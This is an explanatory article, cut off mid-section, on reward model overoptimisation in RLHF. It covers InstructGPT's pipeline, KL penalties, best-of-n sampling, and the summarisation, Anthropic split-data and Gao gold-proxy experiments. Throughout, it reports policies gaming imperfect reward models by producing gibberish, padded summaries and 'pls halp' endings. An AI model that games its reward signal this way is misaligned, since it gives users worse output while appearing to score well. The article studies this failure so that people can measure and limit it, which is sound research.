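# Experiments on reward model overoptimisation in RLHF

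## The RLHF pipeline and how overoptimisation is measured

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements about which responses are better. These judgements are slow and expensive to collect, so developers gather a limited number, train a second model (the reward model) to predict them, and then train the language model to score well with the reward model. Because the reward model's predictions are imperfect, past some point further training raises the score but lowers the quality of the responses, which researchers call overoptimisation. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, traces the pattern back to early RLHF systems and also reports it across later training methods and model sizes.

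Experiments on overoptimisation mostly use a smaller-scale version of the pipeline behind InstructGPT, a family of instruction-following models that OpenAI built in 2022. OpenAI developed the pipeline from its earlier work on text continuation (2019) and summarisation (2020), and textbooks still teach its stages.

### From demonstrations to a reward model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) started from GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, in sizes of 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters. A pretrained model continues text but follows instructions unreliably, so about 40 contractors wrote example answers, called demonstrations, for 12,725 training prompts. The contractors had also written most of the prompts, while 1,430 came from customers. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate these demonstrations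 token by token. The result is the starting policy. In reinforcement learning, a policy is whatever picks the actions, here a language model picking tokens.

To produce the comparison data, contractors then ranked between four and nine responses to each of 33,207 training prompts. A ranking of K responses contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so each prompt gave between 6 and 36 comparisons, less any ties. Most of the responses came from SFT models, and a few came from models further along in training. Any two contractors agreed on about 73% of comparisons, so the training data itself contained a good deal of disagreement.

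The reward model is itself a language model, with the last layer swapped for one that outputs a single number. Ouyang and colleagues trained one with 6 billion parameters and used it for policies of all three sizes, because training was less stable at 175 billion and the larger model would have cost far more to run. Write x for the prompt and y for a response. For each pair, training minimises

−log σ(r(x, y_preferred) − r(x, y_rejected)),

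where r is the reward model's score and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If the two responses get equal scores, the loss is 0.69. If the preferred response leads by two points it drops to 0.13, and if it trails by two points it rises to 2.13. Training therefore pushes the scores of preferred and rejected responses apart, hardest where the order is wrong.

This loss is based on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of choice in which the probability that someone prefers one response to another is σ of the difference in the responses' scores. A response that scores one point higher has a 73% chance of being preferred, and a two-point lead raises this to 88%. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the model's assumptions: preferences are transitive, a single number captures them, only the difference in scores matters, and comparisons are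 independent of each other and of who makes them. People routinely violate these assumptions. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) gives the example of cycles, in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A because a different attribute dominates each comparison. No assignment of scores can reproduce a cycle. Annotators also differ in their preferences, and pairwise choices alone do not contain enough information to identify the groups with different preferences. Some of a reward model's error would therefore remain no matter how much more data of the same kind was added.

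Reward scores also have no natural zero. Adding five points to every score leaves the differences between scores unchanged, so the loss and the predicted preferences don't change either. The constant can even differ between prompts, since both responses in a pair answer the same prompt. A score of 3 therefore means nothing by itself. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a reward model as "not an absolute measurement device", and researchers have to pick a zero by convention. Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scores so that the contractors' demonstrations averaged zero. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, set the starting policy's average to zero, so a positive score means that the reward model rates a response above that average. Without such a convention, the curves of two reward models cannot be compared on the same axis.

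In a cross-validation test for InstructGPT, reward models predicted the preferences of the contractors who had supplied their training data 72.4% of the time, and those of a held-out group of contractors 69.6% of the time. This accuracy is close to the rate at which contractors agreed with each other. The models still mispredicted more than a quarter of comparisons, and RLHF optimises the policy against a reward that includes such errors.

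### Optimising against the score

The last stage needs prompts but no human labels. Ouyang and colleagues used 31,144 prompts, all from customers. The policy writes a response to a prompt, and the reward model scores it. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm, then makes the response more likely if it scored higher than expected and less likely if it scored lower, and limits how far one update can move the policy. The run used 256,000 responses, so each prompt came up about eight times.

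PPO did not maximise the raw score. The reward for each response was

r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x)),

where π(y|x) is the probability that the current policy gives to the response and π_SFT(y|x) is the probability under the starting policy. Averaged over the policy's own responses, the logarithm is the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat. The subtracted term is the KL penalty and β sets its weight. Suppose training has made some response 22,000 times as likely as it was at the start. Its logarithm is 10, and at InstructGPT's β of 0.02 that costs 0.2 points of reward. In practice, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes, the penalty arrives token by token while the reward model's score arrives once, at the end of the response.

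The penalised reward goes back, within this line of work, to Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. They wanted it partly to keep the responses varied and partly to stop the policy from leaving the region where the reward model's scores are valid. Ouyang and colleagues state the purpose outright as reducing overoptimisation. (Their main models also mixed some ordinary pretraining text into this stage, to repair losses on standard language benchmarks.)

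Contractors preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT, which was trained with RLHF, to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. They preferred even the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. A moderate amount of optimisation against an imperfect reward model clearly helps, and the overoptimisation experiments test how much further it can go before the model's outputs get worse.

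Best-of-n sampling is a much simpler way to optimise. It draws n responses from the starting policy, scores them all and keeps the top one. This requires no further training, but it takes more compute each time the model is used. It can be surprisingly effective. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) trained GPT-3 to answer questions using a text-based web browser. Human judges preferred the best of 64 answers to a single answer from the same model 68% of the time, compared with 58% for reinforcement learning against the same reward model. One reason experimenters like best-of-n is that it depends only on the order of the scores, so shifting or stretching the reward model's scale doesn't affect the result.

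### What counts as overoptimisation

Goodhart's law is the adage that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy in 1975; Gao and colleagues credit the modern wording to a 1996 essay by Keith Hoskin. In RLHF, the measure is the proxy reward model, which the policy trains against and which stands in for human preference or whatever else the experimenter takes as the truth. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines overoptimisation as the regime in which increasing the proxy reward strictly decreases the true reward.

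A toy case adapted from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) illustrates the mechanism. A prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, with true qualities 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The starting policy gives A and B 49% of the time each and C the remaining 2%. The proxy score is 60% true quality and 40% an irrelevant feature, which is 1 for C and 0 for A and B. The proxy scores are therefore 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64. The proxy correctly ranks A above B, and these two make up 98% of the starting policy's responses. Its one serious error is to score C, the worst response, highest.

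With a KL penalty of weight β, the optimal policy is the starting policy with each response's probability multiplied by e^(r/β), where r is the response's reward, and the probabilities then rescaled to sum to one.

| Penalty weight β | KL from the start (nats) | Average proxy score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 0 | 0.454 | 0.743 |
| 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.525 | 0.818 |
| 0.05 | 0.81 | 0.559 | 0.780 |
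| 0.02 | 3.05 | 0.626 | 0.471 |

As the penalty weakens, the policy first shifts from B to A, and the proxy score and true quality both rise. The policy then shifts to C, which makes up 86% of responses in the last row. The proxy score keeps rising, but true quality ends far below where it began.

The true reward can rise by less than the proxy without any overoptimisation. Gao and colleagues consider a proxy that equals the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise. Selecting for a high proxy score then selects partly for high noise, so the true reward rises by only a fraction of the proxy's gain, equal to the variance of the true reward divided by the total variance. If noise and true reward vary equally, half of the apparent improvement is real. But the true reward keeps rising, however hard one optimises. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant called this the "regressional"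 form of Goodhart's law in a 2018 taxonomy.

For the curve to turn down, something else has to go wrong. Gao and colleagues attribute the downturn mostly to the "extremal" form, in which optimisation pushes the policy's responses outside the range of the reward model's training data. In their example, longer answers were better throughout the training comparisons, so the reward model may keep scoring longer answers higher even when the extra words no longer help.

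### Two measurements and a scale

In an ordinary training run, the proxy score rises and the KL divergence stays within its limit. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) points out that these two curves don't show when quality starts to fall. Checking the reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons is not enough either. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, explains that the reward model has to be reliable in the parts of the output space that optimisation moves towards, which the existing comparisons may barely cover. In the toy case above, a test on responses drawn from the starting policy would include C about once in fifty draws.

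An experiment therefore has to record the ground truth separately from the proxy, on the optimised policy's responses. The ground truth can come from human judges or from a larger reward model that stands in for them. Using a second reward model of the same kind is risky. Nakano and colleagues tried a version of this, scoring the answers chosen by one reward model with another trained on a separate split of the comparisons. The second model's scores predicted human preference well up to n = 64. The researchers expected these scores to be too optimistic for large enough n, because a validation model with similar weaknesses would eventually become overoptimised too.

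The experiment also needs a measure of how much optimisation has happened for its horizontal axis. The penalty weight β is a poor choice. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained three policies from the same start against the same reward model, and lowering β from 0.10 to 0.07 and then 0.05 raised the KL divergence from 3.8 nats to 9.4 and then 19.0. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds could end at quite different KL divergences. They therefore adjusted β during training, by at most 2% per step, until the run settled at a chosen KL. Most later work plots KL divergence instead of β.

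OpenAI's 2022 blog post *Measuring Goodhart's law* illustrates the size of a nat. If one samples from the starting policy until a response falls in some set, and accepts that response, the resulting distribution is −log p nats from the starting policy, where p is the chance that a single sample falls in the set. For a set that one sample in a thousand falls into, the distance is 6.9 nats.

Best-of-n does something similar, with a slightly smaller cost. Rank all possible responses by proxy score and let u be a response's position, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A single sample has a uniformly distributed u. The best of n samples has density n·u^(n−1), which piles up near 1. The KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of that density, log n + (n−1) log u, taken over best-of-n's own choices. The average of log u there is −1/n, and so

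KL = log n − (n−1)/n.

This gives 1.40 nats for n = 10, 5.91 for n = 1,000 and 10.0 for n = 60,000. The distance grows logarithmically with n, so best-of-n applies only light optimisation. In the settings OpenAI had studied by 2022, reinforcement learning typically reached about 10 nats before the true objective began to fall. Best-of-n needs around 60,000 samples per prompt to reach the same distance.

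For years researchers treated the formula for the KL divergence of best-of-n as exact. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is only an upper bound. In their counterexample, a model answers 0 or 1 with equal probability, and 1 has the higher reward. Best-of-n can at most make the model always answer 1, which is a KL divergence of log 2, or 0.69 nats, from the original model, but the formula's value grows without limit as n increases. The formula is accurate when the n samples are unlikely to contain the same response twice, which is usually true of paragraph-length answers but often not of one-word answers.

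The same KL divergence from the initial policy also corresponds to different gains in reward under different optimisers. Stiennon and colleagues compared best-of-n and PPO policies with the same average proxy reward and found that human judges rated them about equally, though the PPO policies had a larger KL divergence. A KL axis is therefore good for comparing runs of one method. When best-of-n and PPO curves are plotted on the same KL axis, PPO appears to improve and deteriorate more slowly.

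### One pool of samples for every n

Best-of-n has one more convenience, and many of the published curves depend on it. The obvious way to estimate the true quality of best-of-1,000 is to draw 1,000 responses, keep the winner, record its ground-truth score and repeat many times. That spends 1,000 samples on each data point, and the samples do not get reused for other values of n. Nakano and colleagues instead draw one pool of N responses per prompt and average over every possible subset of size n. This needs no enumeration. Sort the pool by proxy score from lowest to highest. The response in position i wins exactly those subsets that contain it and n−1 responses from below it, so its weight is

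C(i−1, n−1) / C(N, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The estimate is the weighted sum of the ground-truth scores, averaged over prompts. It is unbiased, because each subset of the pool is a fair draw of n responses.

For example, a pool of four responses contains six pairs, so n = 2 gives six comparisons. The response with the lowest proxy score wins none of them, the next wins one, the next two and the highest three, so the weights are 0, 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. If the ground-truth scores, in the same order, are 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.6, the response the proxy ranks highest is only second best, and the estimate for n = 2 is 0.68. The same four responses give 0.55 for n = 1 (the plain average), 0.675 for n = 3 and 0.6 for n = 4. Quality rises and then falls, so four samples are enough to produce a complete, though very noisy, overoptimisation curve. The noise is worst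 when n is close to the pool size N, because nearly all the weight is then on a few top-ranked responses, and at n = N it is all on one.

### What an experimenter has to decide

An overoptimisation experiment needs a ground truth that stays fixed throughout. In InstructGPT, the contractors who labelled the training comparisons were told to put helpfulness first, while those who judged the final models put truthfulness and harmlessness first. That may be sensible for a product, but in an experiment it would make the proxy's errors hard to separate from the effects of changing the standard.

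Experimenters must choose the sizes of the policy and the proxy reward model. Stiennon and colleagues kept the two equal, so their main runs cannot separate the effect of policy size from that of reward model size. Ouyang and colleagues held the reward model at 6 billion parameters while varying the policy, partly to make the two effects easier to separate. Experimenters must also choose how many comparisons to train the proxy on, whose responses are compared, and how many of the labels are wrong.

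Whether a remedy prevents overoptimisation can depend on the optimiser. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) tested two cautious ways of combining several reward models. Neither showed overoptimisation under best-of-n, but under PPO they only reduced it, and removing it completely also required a small KL penalty.

Finally, the result depends on where optimisation stops. Nakano and colleagues ended their reinforcement learning runs at 10.5, 6.8 and about 12 nats for their small, medium and large models. Their best system, which used best-of-64 sampling, reached 3.2 nats by the formula. A curve that ends before its peak cannot show a decline, so a finding of no overoptimisation holds only up to the largest KL tested.

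## Human preferences as the ground truth

One early case of overoptimisation was so extreme that it was obvious without human ratings. In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues trained GPT-2 to continue passages from books in a positive tone, using a classifier trained on Amazon reviews as the reward. When they trained without a KL penalty, the policy continued every passage in the published samples with the same string of words, which included "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". The classifier rated this output 99.97% positive. Adding a bonus for randomness produced different gibberish with about the same score.

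These samples don't show at what point between ordinary prose and gibberish the quality peaked. The classifier was also trained on product reviews rather than on human comparisons of the kind of text it was scoring. To find the peak for a reward model trained on human preferences, researchers have to ask people to judge samples from several stages of optimisation.

### Reddit summaries judged by people

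In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues used human preferences as the ground truth for summaries of Reddit posts. Reddit users often add a short summary to a long post, and the researchers used these as references. They measured a policy's quality by how often labellers preferred its summary to the reference.

For the overoptimisation experiment, the researchers used a 1.3-billion-parameter reward model from partway through the project, trained on about 47,000 comparisons. They trained PPO policies against it with a range of KL penalties. Labellers compared the policies' summaries with the reference summaries, and the researchers plotted the results alongside the reward model's predictions.

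Light optimisation improved the summaries, as the reward model predicted. With more optimisation, labellers preferred the summaries less often than predicted, and then their preference declined. Eventually, labellers chose a policy's summaries less often the higher the reward model scored them.

The published samples include some from a policy that had moved 250 nats from its starting point. One Reddit user wrote in his own summary that he was 28 and wanted to learn gymnastics. The policy's version begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons". Most of its summaries describe somebody as stubbornly doing something, and several end in "pls halp". They are long and badly written, but unlike the gibberish of 2019, they still give a rough idea of what each post is about.

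The reversal was between policies, and a reward model can overrate a policy as a whole while still picking the better of two of its summaries more often than not. The project's final 6.7-billion-parameter reward model agreed with labellers on 69.7% of pairs from the supervised model of the same size, and on 62.3% of pairs from the final RLHF policy. Labellers' agreement with each other also fell, from 70.8% to about 60%, so some of the reward model's drop probably came from pairs of summaries that were hard for anyone to tell apart.

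The curve also describes only one, earlier reward model. The final reward models were trained on about 65,000 comparisons, including over 8,000 between summaries from policies optimised against the earlier model. The 1.3-billion-parameter policy trained against its final reward model ended 18 nats from its starting point, and labellers still preferred its summaries to the references 61% of the time. Quality may therefore peak at different distances for different reward models, but the researchers did not publish a PPO curve for the newer ones.

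### What the reward model got wrong

Stiennon and colleagues also trained seven reward models, from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons. Each doubling of the data raised accuracy on held-out comparisons by about 1.1 percentage points, and each doubling of the model's size raised it by about 1.8. Over the full ranges tested, that amounts to about 3 points from more data and about 11 from larger models. The 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on all the data was approaching the accuracy of a single human. But the experiment measured only accuracy, so it doesn't show how much further a policy can safely optimise against a more accurate reward model.

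An accuracy figure also doesn't show whether a reward model's errors are biased in one direction, which a policy can exploit. To look for such biases, the researchers had labellers make small edits that improved existing summaries. Other labellers and the reward models then chose between the old and new versions. When the edit shortened the summary, labellers preferred the new version 76.4% of the time, but the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model preferred it only 62.6% of the time. (An appendix gives 76.2% and 66.0%.) When the edit lengthened the summary, the rates were almost equal, at 88.6% for labellers and 89.2% for the reward model, according to the appendix. The reward model was therefore good at recognising improvements unless they shortened the summary. The policies learned to write longer summaries, though labellers also tended to like these. Adjusting for length lowered the policies'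 preference rate against the reference summaries by about 5 percentage points.

Another test may help explain the "pls halp" endings. The researchers took reference summaries of posts from r/tifu, a forum for embarrassing stories, and added "What should I do?" to the end. The posters weren't asking for advice, so the addition made the summaries worse. The 1.3-billion-parameter reward model still scored the altered version higher about 66% of the time. Well over half of the posts in the dataset came from relationship forums, where people often do ask for advice, and the overoptimised policy seems to have taken this pattern to an extreme.

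The 6.7-billion-parameter reward model made this mistake only about 26% of the time. But when choosing between a post's title and the same title repeated twice, it preferred the single title just 58% of the time, compared with 85% for the smaller model.

Overoptimisation also happens with metrics not trained on human preferences. ROUGE scores a summary by the words and phrases it shares with a reference summary. Stiennon and colleagues drew up to 2,048 summaries per post from the 1.3-billion-parameter supervised model and kept the best one according to either ROUGE or one of three reward models. Human preference for the chosen summaries peaked sooner, and at a much lower level, with ROUGE than with the reward models. Best-of-2,048 is only 6.6 nats from the starting policy by the usual formula, so ROUGE stopped being useful after little optimisation. ROUGE agreed with labellers about 57% of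 the time on pairs of summaries from the supervised models, but no more often than chance on pairs from the RLHF policies.

Stiennon and colleagues' PPO policies wrote better summaries at 6.7 billion parameters than at 1.3 billion. But the reward model and the value function, which PPO uses to estimate how much reward to expect, grew along with the policy, so any of the three could have caused the improvement. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) later reproduced the improvement with size using Pythia, a family of open language models. Their 2.8-billion and 6.9-billion-parameter models both outperformed the 1.3-billion-parameter model OpenAI had released.

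### Splitting the comparisons in half

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic looked for overoptimisation in a chat assistant without collecting new human judgements. They considered it more rigorous to have people compare versions of the policy from different stages of training, but this was "slow and expensive". They therefore also borrowed from supervised learning the practice of holding back part of the data for testing. They split their existing human comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They then optimised the policy against one, the training reward model, and used the other, the test reward model, only to score the results.

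Each half of the dataset had about 70,000 comparisons. The reward models and policies each came in seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. Policies of every size trained against a 52-billion-parameter reward model in one set of runs and against a reward model of their own size in another. Test reward models of all seven sizes scored every policy. Unlike Stiennon and colleagues' PPO runs, this design can separate the effect of reward model size from that of policy size. The KL penalty coefficient β was 0.001, a twentieth of InstructGPT's, and responses were limited to 32 tokens.

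The two reward models' scores stayed close until the policy had trained on about 150,000 responses. After that, the training reward model gave a higher average score than the test reward model. A similar gap eventually appeared in all the runs.

Bai and colleagues concluded that larger reward models are more robust. Their most direct evidence is a comparison of the two sets of runs, in which policies trained against small reward models eventually scored poorly on a 52-billion-parameter test reward model. This comparison somewhat favours the large training reward models, though, because a test model of the same size may share more of their errors. The small policies were also harder to train stably, probably because nearly all the responses in the comparison data came from 52-billion-parameter models and looked quite different from the small policies' own.

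The split can detect only errors that the two reward models don't share. Suppose the training reward model's score is q + s + a and the test reward model's is q + s + b, where q is the true quality, s is any error the two models share, and a and b are errors specific to each half of the data. The gap between the scores is a − b, so s cancels out no matter how large it becomes.

The two reward models could easily have shared errors, since the same crowdworkers supplied both halves of the preference data by judging responses from the same models. For instance, Bai and colleagues report that crowdworkers often preferred responses containing web links that didn't work. If both reward models learned this preference, a policy that made up links would score higher on both, and no gap would appear. The researchers called the experiments inconclusive for this reason. People's opinion of the policy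 could have started to fall well before 150,000 responses.

A gap doesn't prove that quality is falling, since independent noise in a and b would create one even while the policy kept improving.

Human judges, like those in the Reddit experiment, can catch errors that two reward models share, but they can't catch their own errors. Ziegler and colleagues' labellers preferred one policy's Reddit summaries to the human-written ones 96% of the time, even though most of its summaries consisted of sentences copied from the posts. The researchers suspected that some labellers were mainly checking for copying, which is a quick way to confirm that a summary is accurate.

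Bai and colleagues compared a later assistant's reward model scores with human judgements. Crowdworkers chatted with versions of the assistant from different stages of training and chose between their responses. The assistant improved significantly, but by less than its reward model had predicted. Part of this shortfall came from a difference between the training and test conversations, rather than from the policy exploiting the reward model. During training, the policy added a single response to a conversation that other models had written, but in the human test the models being compared wrote every response. When the reward model scored the crowdworkers' actual conversations, a significant part of the discrepancy disappeared. Experiments with human judges therefore need test conversations that match the training ones, or the change of setting will look like overoptimisation.

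Where the two reward models diverge also depends on the data. *Dataset Featurization* (2025) repeated the split experiment using best-of-n instead of reinforcement learning. On the comparisons Anthropic released from Bai and colleagues' project, a limited gap appeared only at high n. On SHP, a dataset of preferences inferred from Reddit votes, the two reward models diverged from about n = 4, only 0.6 nats from the starting policy.

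### Reward and the square root of KL

Bai and colleagues also found that, for much of training, the reward model's score rose roughly linearly with the square root of the KL divergence. Doubling the gain in score therefore took about four times the KL divergence.

They explain this with an argument about small changes. Suppose a policy gives two responses half the time each, with rewards of 1 and 0. Moving 10 percentage points of probability to the better response raises the average reward by 0.1 and produces a KL divergence of 0.020 nats from the starting policy. Moving 20 points raises the reward by 0.2 and produces a divergence of 0.082 nats, about four times as much. In general, the reward grows in proportion to a small change in the policy, while the KL divergence grows with the square of the change. This holds only if the starting policy isn't already at a maximum of the reward, which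 is a safe assumption before any optimisation.

The lines for policies of different sizes were roughly parallel when the same reward model was used to train and score them. Bai and colleagues suggested that researchers could therefore estimate a large policy's score after training from its starting score and the results of training a small policy. However, this estimates the reward model's score, which people may not agree with.

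### The cost of human labels

Labellers spent thousands of hours making the training comparisons for Stiennon and colleagues. The researchers also had to train the labellers, answer their questions in a shared chat room, check their work and dismiss the weakest. A single reinforcement learning run for the 6.7-billion-parameter policy also took about 320 GPU-days. Ziegler and colleagues had to throw away data from unreliable workers, and noted that in a short project, finding reliable workers could easily take more labels than the experiment.

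The judgements are also noisy. Stiennon and colleagues' labellers agreed with the researchers on 77% of a sample of comparisons, but Bai and colleagues' crowdworkers agreed with Anthropic's researchers on only about 63%. In one of Ziegler and colleagues' tests, labellers preferred a summarisation policy trained with 60,000 labels to one trained with 30,000 only 40% of the time. The researchers thought this was probably noise. Repeating the training with different random seeds would have helped to check, but human labels made that expensive.

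Suppose that labellers prefer one policy's summaries to the references 60% of the time and another's 55%. For that difference to be twice its standard error, each policy needs about 780 comparisons. A curve with ten policies then needs about 7,800, and curves for seven reward models need about 55,000, nearly as many as are in Stiennon and colleagues' entire training set. The experimenter can't reuse old judgements, because each new policy writes new summaries.

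Gao and colleagues wrote in 2022 that overoptimisation had been observed often but "not carefully measured due to the expense of collecting human preference data". Ziegler and colleagues had already used their Amazon-review classifier as a mock labeller in 2019. They could train a reward model that worked nearly as well as the classifier using 20,000 to 60,000 of its simulated choices. Gao and colleagues used the same idea to study overoptimisation, replacing human labellers with a large reward model.

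## A large reward model in place of humans

Gao and colleagues took the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT and treated its scores as the truth. This gold reward model labelled all the comparisons and later scored all the optimised responses. The response with the higher gold score counts as better by definition, even where people would disagree.

The researchers then trained smaller reward models, called proxies, to predict which response the gold model would score higher. A proxy learns from a limited sample of gold labels, much as an ordinary reward model learns from a limited sample of human labels. The researchers optimised policies against the proxies and tracked the gold score throughout. Later experimenters copied the design, and in 2026 *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* repeated it with a 70-billion-parameter gold model.

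### Making the proxies

The policies were GPT-3-series models fine-tuned for two epochs (two passes through the data) on InstructGPT's demonstrations. Most experiments used a policy with 1.2 billion parameters. This policy generated pairs of responses to the same prompts, and the researchers labelled the response with the higher gold score as preferred. They made 100,000 comparisons this way and held back 10% for testing.

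The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. (Two even smaller ones did little better than guessing and didn't fit the trend, so the researchers left them out.)

The labels contain no noise, because the gold model always labels the same pair the same way. Gao and colleagues also tried drawing each label at random according to the gold model's confidence, so that pairs with close scores could be labelled either way. The results were noisier, and they went back to fixed labels.

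Fixed labels record only which response won, so a win by 0.01 points gets the same label as a win by 3 points, and the proxy's scores don't reflect how confident the gold model was. The researchers corrected for this by multiplying each proxy's scores by the constant that best fitted a set of soft labels, which record the gold model's probability of preferring each response. They also rescaled the gold scores to have a standard deviation of 1, a step they later decided was unnecessary. Setting the starting policy's average score to zero for every reward model then lets proxy and gold scores share an axis. The distance between the two curves, the proxy–gold gap, shows how much the proxy overstates the improvement.

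All this rescaling happened after the experiments. It can't change which responses best-of-n picks. It probably makes no difference to PPO either, because Adam, the algorithm that updates the policy's parameters, is insensitive to the overall scale of the loss.

For best-of-n, the researchers used the pooled estimator and the usual KL formula. For PPO, they used mostly default settings. Unlike Ouyang and colleagues, they set the KL penalty to zero, except in one experiment that studied the penalty.

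In one published example, best-of-n used a proxy with 12 million parameters to choose responses to the question "What is full of holes but still holds water?"

| n | Chosen response, in brief | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ramble about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 3 | A pipe that has trouble staying full | 0.03 | −0.02 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something for stirring or moving liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
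| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | A bore hole in a rock | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The right answer is among the first ten samples, but the proxy scores several wrong answers higher. The gold score varies so much that a trend appears only in the average over many questions. The gold model also scores the pothole slightly above the sponge, so the pothole counts as the better answer in this experiment.

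### The shape of the gold curve

Gao and colleagues plotted the average gold score against the square root of the KL divergence, which they called d. Bai and colleagues' argument for the square root covers only small changes to the policy, but *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* gives a reason that holds at any KL divergence. If the true rewards of the starting policy's responses are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, a policy at a KL divergence of K from the starting policy can raise the average by at most σ√(2K). Even with a perfect reward model, the average can therefore rise by at most about 1.41σ per unit of d.

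With imperfect proxies, the gold score rose and then fell. Two formulas fitted the curves well:

- for best-of-n, R(d) = d(α − βd)
- for PPO, R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here R is the average gold score, and the logarithm is natural. The researchers fitted α and β to the data, and both can depend on the proxy's size and the number of comparisons. A larger α makes the gold score rise faster, and a larger β makes it peak earlier and lower. The two methods have separate coefficients, and β has a different role in each formula, so best-of-n's β can't be meaningfully compared with PPO's.

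Each formula gives the point at which optimisation should stop. For best-of-n, the slope of the curve is α − 2βd, which reaches zero at

d = α/2β, where R = α²/4β.

The score peaks at d = α/2β, which a caption in the paper mistakenly gives as the maximum score itself. The curve returns to zero at d = α/β, which is twice the distance of the peak and therefore four times the KL divergence.

For PPO, the slope is α − β − β log d, which reaches zero at

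d = exp(α/β − 1), where R = βd.

The peak's height follows because log d equals α/β − 1 there, so the bracket α − β log d equals β. The curve returns to zero at d = exp(α/β), which is about 2.7 times the peak's distance and 7.4 times its KL divergence.

To illustrate, the table below uses invented coefficients, with α = 1 for best-of-n, α = 0.6 for PPO, and β = 0.2 for both.

| KL (nats) | d | Gold score, best-of-n | Gold score, PPO |
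|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 6.25 | 2.5 | 1.25 (peak) | 1.04 |
| 10 | 3.16 | 1.16 | 1.17 |
| 25 | 5 | 0 | 1.39 |
| 54.6 | 7.39 | – | 1.48 (peak) |
| 100 | 10 | – | 1.39 |
| 403 | 20.1 | – | 0 |

The best-of-n peak at 6.25 nats corresponds to about 1,400 samples per prompt. The score would fall back to zero only at about 200 billion samples, so in practice best-of-n can reach only the first part of its decline, while PPO has no such limit.

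PPO's curve is also flatter around its peak, whatever the coefficients. At twice the peak's KL divergence, the best-of-n formula gives 83% of the peak score and the PPO formula gives 92%. If the formula holds, training with PPO for somewhat too long therefore lowers the score only slightly.

### How well the formulas predict

The researchers chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then ran best-of-n up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, and the formula predicted the new gold scores well. Such advance predictions are rare for fitted curves, but the extrapolation was modest, since sixty times as many samples raise d only from 2.4 to 3.2.

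The KL values on the horizontal axis are also less certain at such large n, because the formula for them gives only an upper bound. Beirami and colleagues guarantee its accuracy only if n² times the probability of the most likely response is far below 1. At n = 60,000, every response would need a probability far below one in 3.6 billion. A short answer such as "A sponge" is too probable to meet that condition, though long answers easily can.

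The test of the PPO formula was easier to pass. Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing all the data, then fitted its coefficients to the low-KL part of each curve and checked how well the result matched the rest. This tests whether the coefficients extrapolate, but they already knew that a curve of this shape would fit.

They had tried other formulas for PPO because log d goes to minus infinity as d approaches zero, which makes their curve infinitely steep at the start. Replacing log d with log(1 + d) fixes this, but the new formula extrapolated much worse. They also tried d(α − βd^γ), which starts with a finite slope but needs a third coefficient. The best fits had a small γ, for which d^γ is close to 1 + γ log d, so this formula gives nearly the same curve as the one they kept.

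The flaw probably matters little in practice. With the invented PPO coefficients above and a σ of 1, the formula exceeds the theoretical ceiling of 1.41 per unit of d only below about 0.0003 nats. But the researchers had no theory to derive the formula from, and chose it because it fitted the data.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula also fits data from policies trained directly on comparisons, without a reward model. It used GPT-4's judgements in place of gold scores. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence.

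Gao and colleagues never found a satisfactory formula for the proxy score. It looks nearly straight when plotted against d, but the best-of-n curves bend slightly, and a straight line extrapolated badly. The formulas for the gold score fitted the proxy score with a much smaller β, but underestimated it at high KL. This is a practical limitation because developers in real training can see the proxy score but not the gold score.

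### Larger proxies and more comparisons

Gao and colleagues measured how much further a policy can safely optimise against a larger reward model. They varied only the size of the proxy reward model, keeping the policy at 1.2 billion parameters and the training set at 90,000 comparisons.

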